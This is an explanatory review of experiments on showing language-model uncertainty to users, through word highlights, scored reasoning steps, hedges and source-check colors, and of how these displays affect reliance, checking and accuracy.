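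Even so, most translators said the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. Some called the highlights "more of an eye distraction". The highlights from human edits came closest to marking what a translator would want to change, but even they got little praise.

But professionals do not all change the same words. Only about half of translators' edits in that condition fell inside the highlights, and they left most of the highlighted text unchanged. In the code exercises, tests showed whether a repair worked, but a sentence can have several good translations. A professional is also responsible for the whole text and has to read all of it anyway, so highlights can save little time. Some translators noticed that the highlights had missed errors, so they ignored the highlights and checked every sentence.

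### Readers who cannot judge the marked words

In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) asked 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish to imagine passing on official COVID-19 advice to a Spanish-speaking neighbor. For each of 20 translations, participants decided whether it was safe to share or needed a bilingual person to check it. They made each decision first without help and then with one of four kinds of feedback.

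Highlights from XCOMET, the detector in the translators' study, were the only aid that did not significantly improve decisions. A language model's written assessment and a translation of the Spanish back into English both helped. A table of questions about the text worked best, with one answer to each question from the English original and another from the back-translation. If the first answer was to stay at home for ten days and the second was two days, the reader could see that something was wrong and that it mattered.

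Spanish words were highlighted in three colors for minor, major and critical errors. The participants could not tell what a highlighted word meant or whether the program was right about it, whereas a translator can look at the same word and correct it.

### Tests with newer models

The three main experiments used models several generations old. Current models make fewer errors, but a larger share of those errors may be made repeatedly and with high confidence, and highlights based on the model's uncertainty would miss them. The follow-up studies in code used models from 2024, and none repeated the original experiment.

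*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested highlighting in GPT-4o's advice on 400 people. Participants answered two hard logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, which was sometimes wrong, and answered again. Some got the plain advice. Others got it with uncertain words highlighted, with a warning to verify it, or without the final answer, which they had to work out themselves.

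Of the three changes to the advice, highlighting had the least effect on how much people relied on the advice, and it lowered their opinion of it. In general, the changes led people to reject more wrong advice but also more good advice. Only the simple warning improved the balance between rejecting wrong advice and accepting good advice, and only on the logic questions.

These participants had to decide whether GPT-4o's answer was better than their own. Highlighting a word in an argument helps with that only if the reader can tell whether the conclusion depends on that word. Bo and colleagues also chose questions that a search engine could not answer. The highlights could make participants doubt the advice, but unlike the car buyers, participants could not look up the answer.

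## A medical question experiment comparing words, reasoning steps and whole answers

The experiments with code, car searches and translations highlighted words or short spans, so they can't show whether people would respond differently to a score for a larger unit. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared uncertainty shown at three levels of the same answers: single words, reasoning steps and the whole answer.

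### Eight questions with fixed answers

The 192 participants lived in the United States and did not work in medicine. Nearly all had a university degree and had used language models before. Each answered eight yes-or-no questions about drugs and diseases, such as whether an adult who has never had chickenpox can get shingles. Before answering each one, they read a response of one or two paragraphs by GPT-4o mini. Four of the model's eight responses were wrong, and every participant saw the same text.

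The wrong answers were fluent and detailed. One stated that the FDA, the US drug regulator, had approved spironolactone for acne, and explained how the drug acts on hormones. Doctors prescribe it for acne, but the FDA has not approved that use. Participants had links to sources and a Google search panel, and both could help them spot such errors. The sources listed under the spironolactone answer included "Off-label use of spironolactone in acne", and "off-label" means without approval for that purpose.

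Villavicencio and colleagues randomly assigned 48 people to each of the three displays and another 48 to a version with no uncertainty scores. Participants then chose yes or no, rated their confidence in their own answer and in the AI's, and reported what they had relied on. The software also logged their clicks and searches.

### How the three displays worked

For the **whole answer**, GPT-4o mini stated its uncertainty as a percentage, and a red bar showed the figure below the text.

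For **reasoning steps**, the model split its answer into a central claim and several arguments for or against it. It gave an uncertainty score for each, and a published procedure then adjusted these scores. Participants saw an interactive diagram linking the central claim to the arguments, with a score on every part.

For **words**, uncertainty was 1 minus the geometric mean of the word's token probabilities, the same average that Abbasli and colleagues used for claims. More uncertain words had a darker red background. Participants could point at a word to see its score, and could move a slider to color only the words above a chosen uncertainty level.

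As with claims, the average can hide doubt about a single token. If the three tokens of "spironolactone" had probabilities of 40, 99 and 99 percent, the word's uncertainty would be only 27 percent, and the word would have no color with the slider at 50 percent.

### Agreement, confidence and checking

An asterisk in the table marks a statistically significant difference from the group without scores.

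| | No scores | Words | Steps | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67% | 73%* | 67% | 66% |
| Gave the right answer | 66% | 65% | 65% | 62% |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.16 | 3.96* | 4.09* |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1 to 5) | 3.58 | 3.62 | 3.44 | 3.50 |
| Reported relying on the AI | 68% | 64% | 74%* | 65% |

Word marks raised agreement with the AI by about 6 percentage points, or roughly one extra agreement for every two participants over the eight questions. The odds ratio was 1.62, which is larger than the overall percentages would suggest because it compares the odds of agreeing for similar participants on the same question.

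The other two displays left agreement almost unchanged but made people less sure of their own answers. Their confidence fell by 0.40 standard deviations with scored steps and 0.23 with a score for the whole answer, which are small to moderate effects.

People who saw the diagram of reasoning steps also did less outside checking. They clicked a link on 32 percent of questions, compared with 56 percent in the group without scores (odds ratio 0.42), and searched the web on 25 percent, compared with 34 percent (odds ratio 0.81). The exact rates are uncertain, because one of the paper's confidence intervals for clicks extends above 100 percent, which is impossible for a share of questions. But participants' own reports also suggest that this group checked less. Twelve people in it said they did no checking, compared with five who saw a whole-answer score and four who saw marked words.

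None of the displays significantly changed accuracy, the time people took or their general opinion of the system.

The main analysis compared each of the three displays with the group without scores on ten outcomes. Of these 30 comparisons, one or two would normally look significant by chance, and the paper mentions no correction for this. Six were significant, so chance is unlikely to explain them all, but it could explain one of the weaker results, such as the rise in agreement when words were marked.

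### When the AI was right and when it was wrong

More agreement is good if the AI is right and bad if it is wrong. The next table separates the two.

| | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| No scores | 83% | 52% |
| Words | 89% | 57% |
| Steps | 82% | 52% |
| Whole answer | 77% | 55% |

Word marks raised agreement by about 6 points in both columns, so they did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. In a separate analysis in the paper, agreement with wrong answers was 47 percent without scores and 58 percent with word marks, which would be a larger increase in over-reliance. In either case, the paper found no significant evidence that a display's effect on agreement depended on whether the AI was right.

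Accuracy stayed level partly because half of the AI's answers were wrong, so agreeing with it more often hurt people's accuracy about as much as it helped. If the AI had been right 90 percent of the time and people had agreed at the same rates, word marks would have raised accuracy from about 79 to 84 percent, but only by making people trust a usually correct system more.

Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that accuracy failed to improve because the questions were hard and because models tend to be overconfident. But overconfidence doesn't fit the whole-answer scores very well. The table shows seven of the eight questions.

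| Question | AI's answer | Uncertainty shown |
|---|---|---|
| Did the FDA approve dupilumab for asthma before chronic rhinosinusitis? | Wrong | 87% |
| Does Benadryl contain more antihistamine than Rhinocort? | Wrong | 75% |
| Has the FDA approved spironolactone for acne? | Wrong | 55% |
| Is uveitis a common symptom of ankylosing spondylitis? | Right | 52% |
| Is deep vein thrombosis a common side effect of Ocella? | Wrong | 42% |
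| Is fever a common symptom of jock itch? | Right | 21% |
| Can an adult who has not had chickenpox get shingles? | Right | 7% |

Pairing each wrong answer on this list with each right one gives 12 pairs, and the wrong answer has the higher uncertainty in 11 of them, which is an AUC of 0.92. Seven answers are far too few to judge the method, though. Someone who rejected every answer with an uncertainty above 50 percent would have got five of these seven questions right, or 71 percent. The people who saw the scores got 62 percent right across all eight questions.

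They may not have known how much weight to give the number. One participant wrote, "I did not understand how the certainty was determined". The scale may also have confused them, since a long bar meant a doubtful answer.

Participants used the scores to some extent when deciding what to check. In the whole-answer group, 51 percent reported using a web search when the AI was wrong and 40 percent when it was right. In the group with scored steps, the odds of clicking a link or searching were about twice as high for wrong answers. The groups with word marks or no scores showed no significant difference between wrong and right answers. People who saw scored steps checked less overall but focused more of their checking on wrong answers, which may be why their accuracy did not fall.

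But checking did not guarantee a right answer. One participant said they carefully verified information by web search and were very confident in the results, yet got only half of the questions right.

### Whether granularity caused the differences

The three displays differed in more than granularity. The word scores came from token probabilities, while the scores for reasoning steps and whole answers came from verbalized confidence. One display used colored text, one a diagram and one a bar. Any of these differences could have affected the participants.

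Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately changed the scoring method and visual form along with the level of granularity. They argue that each level needs its own method and form, and that using a single approach would create unrealistic displays and put some levels at a disadvantage. They chose common, accessible methods because finding the best one for each level would have been a separate research project. They did not select answers for the quality of their scores, because they wanted to show people what current models produce. All three researchers reviewed the displays to check that the scores for the same answer did not obviously conflict.

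These are good reasons if the aim is to compare displays a developer might plausibly use, but the design makes it harder to conclude that granularity itself changed people's behavior. Word marks may have raised agreement because token probabilities are a poor guide to truth. The spironolactone answer repeats the wording of the question, so the model's choice between yes and no may have come down to one word, such as "not". The words after it could then have had high probabilities and little or no color, even though the claim was false.

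The diagram's arguments for and against the claim may have reduced checking even without the scores. One participant who saw the diagram explained not verifying an answer by saying, "I found the AI tool to summarize all key information". No group saw the diagram without scores, so the experiment can't show how much the scores contributed.

A stricter test of granularity would keep the scoring method and the visual form the same. For example, researchers could prompt the model for a confidence score for each step, then show one group a bar beside every step and another group a single bar for the average.

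GPT-4o mini is also a small model from 2024. Newer models would probably get more of these questions right, and people may respond differently to scores from a system that is rarely wrong.

### Warnings that make other headlines look true

Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that word-level marks reassure people, perhaps because readers see a few red words and assume that the rest has passed a check. Psychologists have studied a similar reaction to warnings on news headlines.

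Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, showed 5,271 people 12 true and 12 false political headlines. One group saw no warnings, and the other saw "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on six of the false headlines. The warnings lowered the share of people who rated a marked headline as accurate from 22.0 to 18.7 percent. But they raised it from 22.0 to 22.9 percent for false headlines without a warning, and from 53.0 to 54.2 percent for true ones. This increase in belief in unmarked headlines, called the implied truth effect, was about a third as large as the effect of the warning.

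In a second experiment, 1,568 people said which headlines they would consider sharing. One group saw a more obvious warning, the word "FALSE" stamped in red, on 12 of 16 false headlines. Another group saw those warnings and also saw "TRUE" on 12 of 16 true headlines.

| Would consider sharing | No stamps | Only "FALSE" stamps | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False headlines stamped "FALSE" | n/a | 16% | 14% |
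| False headlines without a stamp | 30% | 36% | 27% |

With only "FALSE" stamps, 38 percent of participants thought that fact-checkers had verified the unstamped headlines. With both stamps, this fell to 16 percent, and the implied truth effect disappeared.

Trusting unmarked headlines more can be rational when some false ones are marked. In the second experiment, half of the 32 headlines were true. The "FALSE" stamps left 20 headlines unmarked, and 16 of those, or 80 percent, were true. But readers also extend the added trust to the few false headlines without a stamp. Adding "TRUE" stamps left four true and four false headlines unmarked, so an unmarked headline was again only 50 percent likely to be true.

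Warnings can therefore do more harm than good if they miss most of the false items. In the second experiment, a "FALSE" stamp reduced sharing of false headlines by about 14 percentage points, while sharing of unstamped false headlines rose by about 6. If those effects stayed the same, the stamps would have to cover about a third of false headlines before total sharing of false news fell. Pennycook and colleagues note that this increase may be smaller when people know that most headlines go unchecked.

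Other tests have not clearly confirmed the effect. In *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, Clayton, Blair and colleagues (2019) tested 2,994 people in May 2017, shortly before the first of these experiments. When other headlines had warnings, belief in unmarked false headlines rose by 0.02 or 0.04 points on a four-point scale, depending on the warning's wording, but neither increase was statistically significant. However, the study had too few participants to detect an effect as small as the one in Pennycook and colleagues' first experiment, which was about 0.03 points on the same scale.

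*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) found that labeling some headlines "AI-generated" had no significant effect on how participants responded to unlabeled ones. Labeling false headlines as false did not significantly raise belief in unlabeled true headlines either. This was an exploratory test, and participants did not take "AI-generated" to mean "false", so a missing "AI-generated" label gave them less reason to believe a headline than it would have if they had.

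### Unmarked claims in an assistant's answer

No study discussed here has shown the implied truth effect for language model output. To show it, an experiment would have to give people the same answer with and without marks on some claims, then measure how strongly they believe the claims that are unmarked in both versions. Villavicencio and colleagues measured only whether people accepted the answer as a whole. Agreement with both right and wrong answers rose, as the effect would predict, but the rise could have other causes.

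*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) comes closest to testing how people read a model's unmarked statements. Participants chose whether to rely on an AI's response or look up the answer themselves. Nearly 90 percent relied on responses that expressed confidence, and about 90 percent looked up the answer when the response expressed doubt. Participants also tended to rely on unmarked statements, which they took as a sign of certainty. The study doesn't show whether marking one claim makes people trust the next one more.

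A further hint comes from *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (2025), in which people corrected transcripts produced by speech recognition software. With one version of the highlighting, the odds that people changed an error were 2.64 times as high if it was highlighted. Yet they reduced the overall error rate by about as much as they did without highlights. They may have overlooked more of the unmarked errors, although the highlighted ones may have been easier to spot anyway.

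Marks could also have the opposite effect and make readers trust the unmarked claims less, since the same model wrote them all. Similarly, Clayton and colleagues found that a general warning about misleading articles lowered belief in true headlines by 0.12 points.

Unmarked claims deserve more trust when the detector is more accurate. Suppose an answer names 80 real entities and 20 invented ones, and a detector marks 14 of the invented ones and 8 of the real ones, as in the earlier example of a probe. Of the 78 unmarked entities, 72 are real, or 92 percent, compared with 80 percent before any marking. Readers can trust the unmarked entities somewhat more, but six of them are still invented. If the detector had marked entities at random, the unmarked ones would deserve no extra trust.

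If an assistant colored only its low-scoring claims, a reader could not distinguish a claim that scored 95 percent from one that nobody had scored. The AlphaFold database avoids this problem by coloring every residue. The "TRUE" stamps suggest another way to reduce the ambiguity. An assistant could use one mark for claims that a source supports and another for doubtful claims, and leave unchecked claims unmarked.

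## Long answers that say why a claim is doubtful and how to check it

A colored word shows readers where an answer may be wrong, but they still have to work out what the error might be and whether it is worth checking. Some researchers have built displays that also give a reason for the doubt and suggest a next step. Others have tested assistants that express their doubt in words.

### How readers deal with doubtful passages

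For *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) first watched 12 daily users of language models read long answers written by the small model Qwen3-8B. Each person read a biography, an account of an event and a scientific explanation, highlighted whatever seemed doubtful, and described what they would do about it.

Mei and colleagues describe three stages: interpretation, evaluation and decision. In interpretation, readers worked out what they doubted, such as a date, a whole paragraph or a conflict between two sentences. One reader asked how something observed in 1054 could have been first detected in 1968.

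During evaluation, readers judged how serious the doubt was. They were suspicious of exact dates and names, vague wording, and claims that conflicted with what they already knew. Readers who knew little about a subject tended to doubt the text in general rather than particular claims.

When deciding what to do, they usually searched the web for names and dates, but asked the model again about vague or unfamiliar points. If a whole passage seemed doubtful, they might ask for a new version or give up on it. They didn't follow up on some doubts because the point didn't matter or would take too long to check.

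### How U-Lens works

U-Lens highlights doubtful parts of an answer, from single words to links between sentences. A panel beside the text lists them with the most doubtful first, and users can hide those below a chosen level of doubt. Clicking one opens a card that explains what may be wrong and suggests an action, such as searching the web or asking another model.

To score words, sentences and passages, the team trained a small statistical model on 7,059 examples from 150 answers. A version of GPT-5.4 with web search had labeled each example as supported or not. The statistical model learned to estimate the chance of support from signals that Qwen3-8B produces as it writes. The priority score is

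priority = 1 − estimated chance of support

A date with a 30 percent chance of support therefore gets a priority of 0.70. For links between parts of the text, another language model checks for tensions, and U-Lens sets the priority to that model's confidence that it has found one.

A low score doesn't include a reason, so the card's explanation is a guess at what may be wrong. For example, a card might suggest that the answer confused two locations. That suggestion gives the user something specific to look up, even though the confusion may not be why the score was low.

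### Five checks on a long answer

Mei and colleagues tested U-Lens on 18 people who had to check an answer before passing it to a teammate and could check only five items. Each person did the task once with U-Lens and once with a simpler display that labeled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. Both displays used the same statistical model. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

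| | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 28.8 min | 22.3 min* |
| Checks spent on items without an error (out of 5) | 1.75 | 0.13* |
| Correct judgments about the checked items | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Quality of the note to the teammate (0 to 5) | 2.75 | 3.59* |
| Mental demand (1 to 7) | 5.6 | 3.9* |

About 97 percent of the items people checked with U-Lens contained an error, but people often failed to confirm the error. Someone who called every checked item wrong would have been right far more often than the participants were. The study measured how well people used their five checks, but not how many errors remained in the text.

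The experiment can't separate the effects of the ranking, the smaller highlights, the reasons and the suggested actions. The ranking probably explains much of the time saved, since participants said they no longer had to decide where to start. The reasons seem to have helped too. One participant said of the sentence labels, "You say this sentence is low-confidence, but what exactly are you questioning?" Ten of the 18 participants said U-Lens helped them decide what to ask a model or look for on a web page. Participants followed its main suggested action in 43 of 90 checks.

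The display also had drawbacks. Eight people found the explanations too long or repetitive, and six worried that jumping between highlights would break up their reading. One admitted to not reading the unmarked text very carefully, and another said they would never check for errors in a sentence U-Lens had not marked. The results might be less impressive with a stronger model, because a display can more easily point to real errors when a text contains many.

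### Tracing doubt to conflicting evidence

Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, tried to base the explanation on what actually made the model uncertain. Their method, CLUE, works on a claim and two or more pieces of evidence:

1. The model gives a probability to each of three verdicts: the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or does neither.
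2. CLUE calculates the uncertainty as the entropy of these probabilities, −Σ p ln p. Entropy is low when one verdict has nearly all the probability and highest when all three are equally likely.
3. It looks at which words the model connected most strongly while choosing a verdict, and groups them into pairs of spans.
4. Another language model labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated.
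5. The first model explains its uncertainty using the three most important pairs.

The entropy is 0.39 when the verdict probabilities are 90, 5 and 5 percent, and rises to 0.94, close to the maximum of 1.10, when they are 50, 40 and 10 percent.

Suppose the claim is that the Nobel committee considered Rosalind Franklin for the 1962 prize, and there are two pieces of evidence: that the committee overlooked her and that she died in 1958. Unlike a score of 0.94, an explanation that contrasted the two would point the reader to the fact that settles the question.

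To test whether the explanations reflected the model's uncertainty, Sun and colleagues inserted random adjectives and adverbs into the input. They then checked whether the explanations tended to mention the inserted words that changed the uncertainty most. With ordinary prompting, the correlation was slightly negative for all three models on both datasets, from −0.03 to −0.13. With CLUE it was positive, but never above 0.09. A second version of CLUE, which also steers the model's attention toward the chosen spans, reached 0.10. Both versions improve on ordinary prompting, but the link is still weak.

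The results with people are also modest. Twelve people ranked three explanations for each of 40 claims, one from ordinary prompting and one from each version of CLUE. A CLUE explanation ranked first for helpfulness 73 percent of the time and for overall quality 68 percent. Because two of the three came from CLUE, random ranking would have put one of them first 67 percent of the time.

People ranked the unsteered version slightly higher for overall quality, although the steered version reflected the uncertainty better. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) suggests that short fragments of text may leave out context that people consider important. CLUE also explains only uncertainty that comes from the evidence, but a low score can have other causes, such as a gap in the model's knowledge.

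*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations made with CLUE's method on a larger group of 208 people. For each of eight claims, participants decided whether to use an AI's verdict or do more research. Everyone saw the AI's certainty as a percentage and could open the two documents the verdict was based on. Some also saw an explanation of the uncertainty, and others saw an explanation of the verdict.

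Participants rated the documents as the most useful information, whichever version they saw. Those given a written explanation used the documents less, but turned to them when the explanation seemed inadequate. Similarly, in the medical question experiment, people who saw a diagram of reasoning steps did less outside checking. An explanation can save readers work, but it can also lead them to rely on it instead of reading the evidence it describes.

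### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

An assistant can also express doubt with a hedge, a phrase that softens a statement. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) compared first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but", with impersonal ones, such as "It's not clear, but".

The researchers asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Three groups saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, and a fourth group had no AI. Four of the AI's eight answers were wrong. For two of the AI groups, the researchers added a hedge to the start of half the answers, chosen at random. Participants could also use any other source. An asterisk marks a significant difference from the AI group without hedges, but the researchers did not report significance tests for the second and third rows.

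| | No hedges | First-person | Impersonal | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 64% | 73%* | 68% | 74%* |
| Correct when the AI was right | 89% | 90% | 89% | 78% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 33% | 48% | 40% | 65% |
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 81% | 75%* | 78% | 58%* |
| Wanted to use the AI (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91* | 3.36 | n/a |

First-person hedges reduced over-reliance without making people reject more right answers overall. But accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of hedge, so it is uncertain whether the first person is better. First-person hedges also significantly reduced people's desire to use the system.

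People without the AI did best partly because the AI was wrong half the time. If it had been right 90 percent of the time and people had behaved the same way, their accuracy would have been about 83 percent when the AI didn't hedge, 86 percent when it hedged in the first person and 77 percent without AI.

Because the hedges were random, they gave no information about which answers were wrong. First-person hedges may simply have made people more careful. When a wrong answer had no hedge, people who saw first-person hedges elsewhere were right 44 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for people who saw impersonal hedges and 33 percent for people who saw none. The result for first-person hedges is the opposite of the implied truth effect.

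A later experiment, reported in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), shows how much the placement of hedges matters. In a joint task, researchers first hedged all of the AI's wrong turns and no others. Acceptance of the wrong turns fell from 59 to 34 percent, with no significant change for correct turns. When the researchers instead placed hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty, 69 percent of the hedged turns were wrong. Acceptance of those wrong turns fell from 57 to 41 percent, but acceptance of the correct turns that were hedged fell from 87 to 49 percent. The overall effects of hedging based on the AI's uncertainty were not statistically significant.

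Words are also an imprecise way to express confidence. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, people relied on 52 percent of answers that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 80 percent of those that began "I'm pretty certain it's". All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 ratings per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little. A hedge at the start of a long answer doesn't show which claim is doubtful unless the assistant names it.

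### What models know and what people think they know

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of a model's internal confidence its answers convey to readers. They showed 301 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Participants saw the model's explanation but not its token probabilities.

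The models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, compared with 0.59 to 0.60 for people who read the models' normal explanations. These people were also generally too confident in the models' answers to multiple-choice questions.

In a second experiment, the team varied the wording and length of the explanations. "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence, but longer explanations raised it without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words) and 0.57 with a bare statement of about nine words. Adding reasons to a display makes it longer, which can make readers overconfident because they may take a detailed explanation as a sign of accuracy.

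The researchers then selected only the responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence. With these responses, people's estimates were better calibrated than with normal explanations and better separated right answers from wrong ones. This result was simulated from existing data, not tested on new participants. The matched wording also did not improve participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions, probably because few knew enough to find a better answer. Across those experiments, when people rejected the model's answer, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model's answers to the same questions were right 39 percent of the time.

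Such matching would work only if assistants changed how they write. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites research in which models rarely hedged and their stated confidence averaged 94 percent regardless of the quality of their explanations.

### Gemini's green and orange highlights

Google has offered a display that marks separate statements in an answer. In 2023 it added the feature to Bard, the assistant it later renamed Gemini, at first only in English, as Search Engine Land reported. Users clicked a button below an answer, and the assistant compared its statements with the results of a Google search. In 2024, Google gave the colors these meanings:

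| Highlight | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Green | The search found content that is probably similar |
| Orange | The search found content that is probably different, or nothing relevant |
| None | Too little information to judge, or not a factual statement |

An orange highlight can mean either that a source contradicts the statement or that the search found nothing, and the reader has to click to find out which. A green highlight links to a page, but Gemini didn't necessarily use that page to write the answer.

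It is unclear whether the feature is still available. A May 2026 video listing from Thoughts Brewing includes a demonstration of it, but by October 2026 Google's *View related sources from Gemini Apps* described only a Sources button that opens a list of links, and did not mention the colors. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) describes citations and links as a common design in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Links let readers check an answer, but they do not show how confident the model is in each claim.

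### Marks for support and marks for doubt

Microsoft's *Google Gemini*, a page in its design library, describes the green and orange highlights as a visual expression of uncertainty. But they show whether a search found support for a statement, not whether the model was unsure when it wrote it, and the two can differ. The table shows what each kind of mark would probably indicate for four kinds of claim.

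| Claim | Search for support | Model's own doubt |
|---|---|---|
| A popular error that the model has learned | Supported | Confident |
| An error the model always repeats, but good sources correct | Contradicted | Confident |
| A true but obscure fact | Nothing found | Doubtful |
| A recent event that is missing from the training data | Supported | Doubtful |

The false claim that the Nobel committee considered Franklin in 1962 could belong in the first row. Many web pages discuss her missing prize, so a search could find similar content and turn the claim green. If the model had learned the claim from such pages, its confidence would also be high, and the two marks together would make the false claim look even more reliable.

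In the second and fourth rows, the search gives the better result. But a search takes time, and sources may not exist for a new or local subject. Mei and colleagues argue that a model's internal signals can help in such cases. Their score combines the two approaches by using those signals to predict whether a web search would support a claim.

Readers may not know what a confidence mark measures. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users about confidence labels and percentages. Some took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right, and others the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again.

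The team also tested several confidence and source displays on 5,151 people. Both types slightly changed how people saw the chatbot, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. In a separate survey of 1,000 users, most said they checked AI answers at least sometimes, mainly by searching elsewhere or looking at the sources rather than using the AI's stated confidence.
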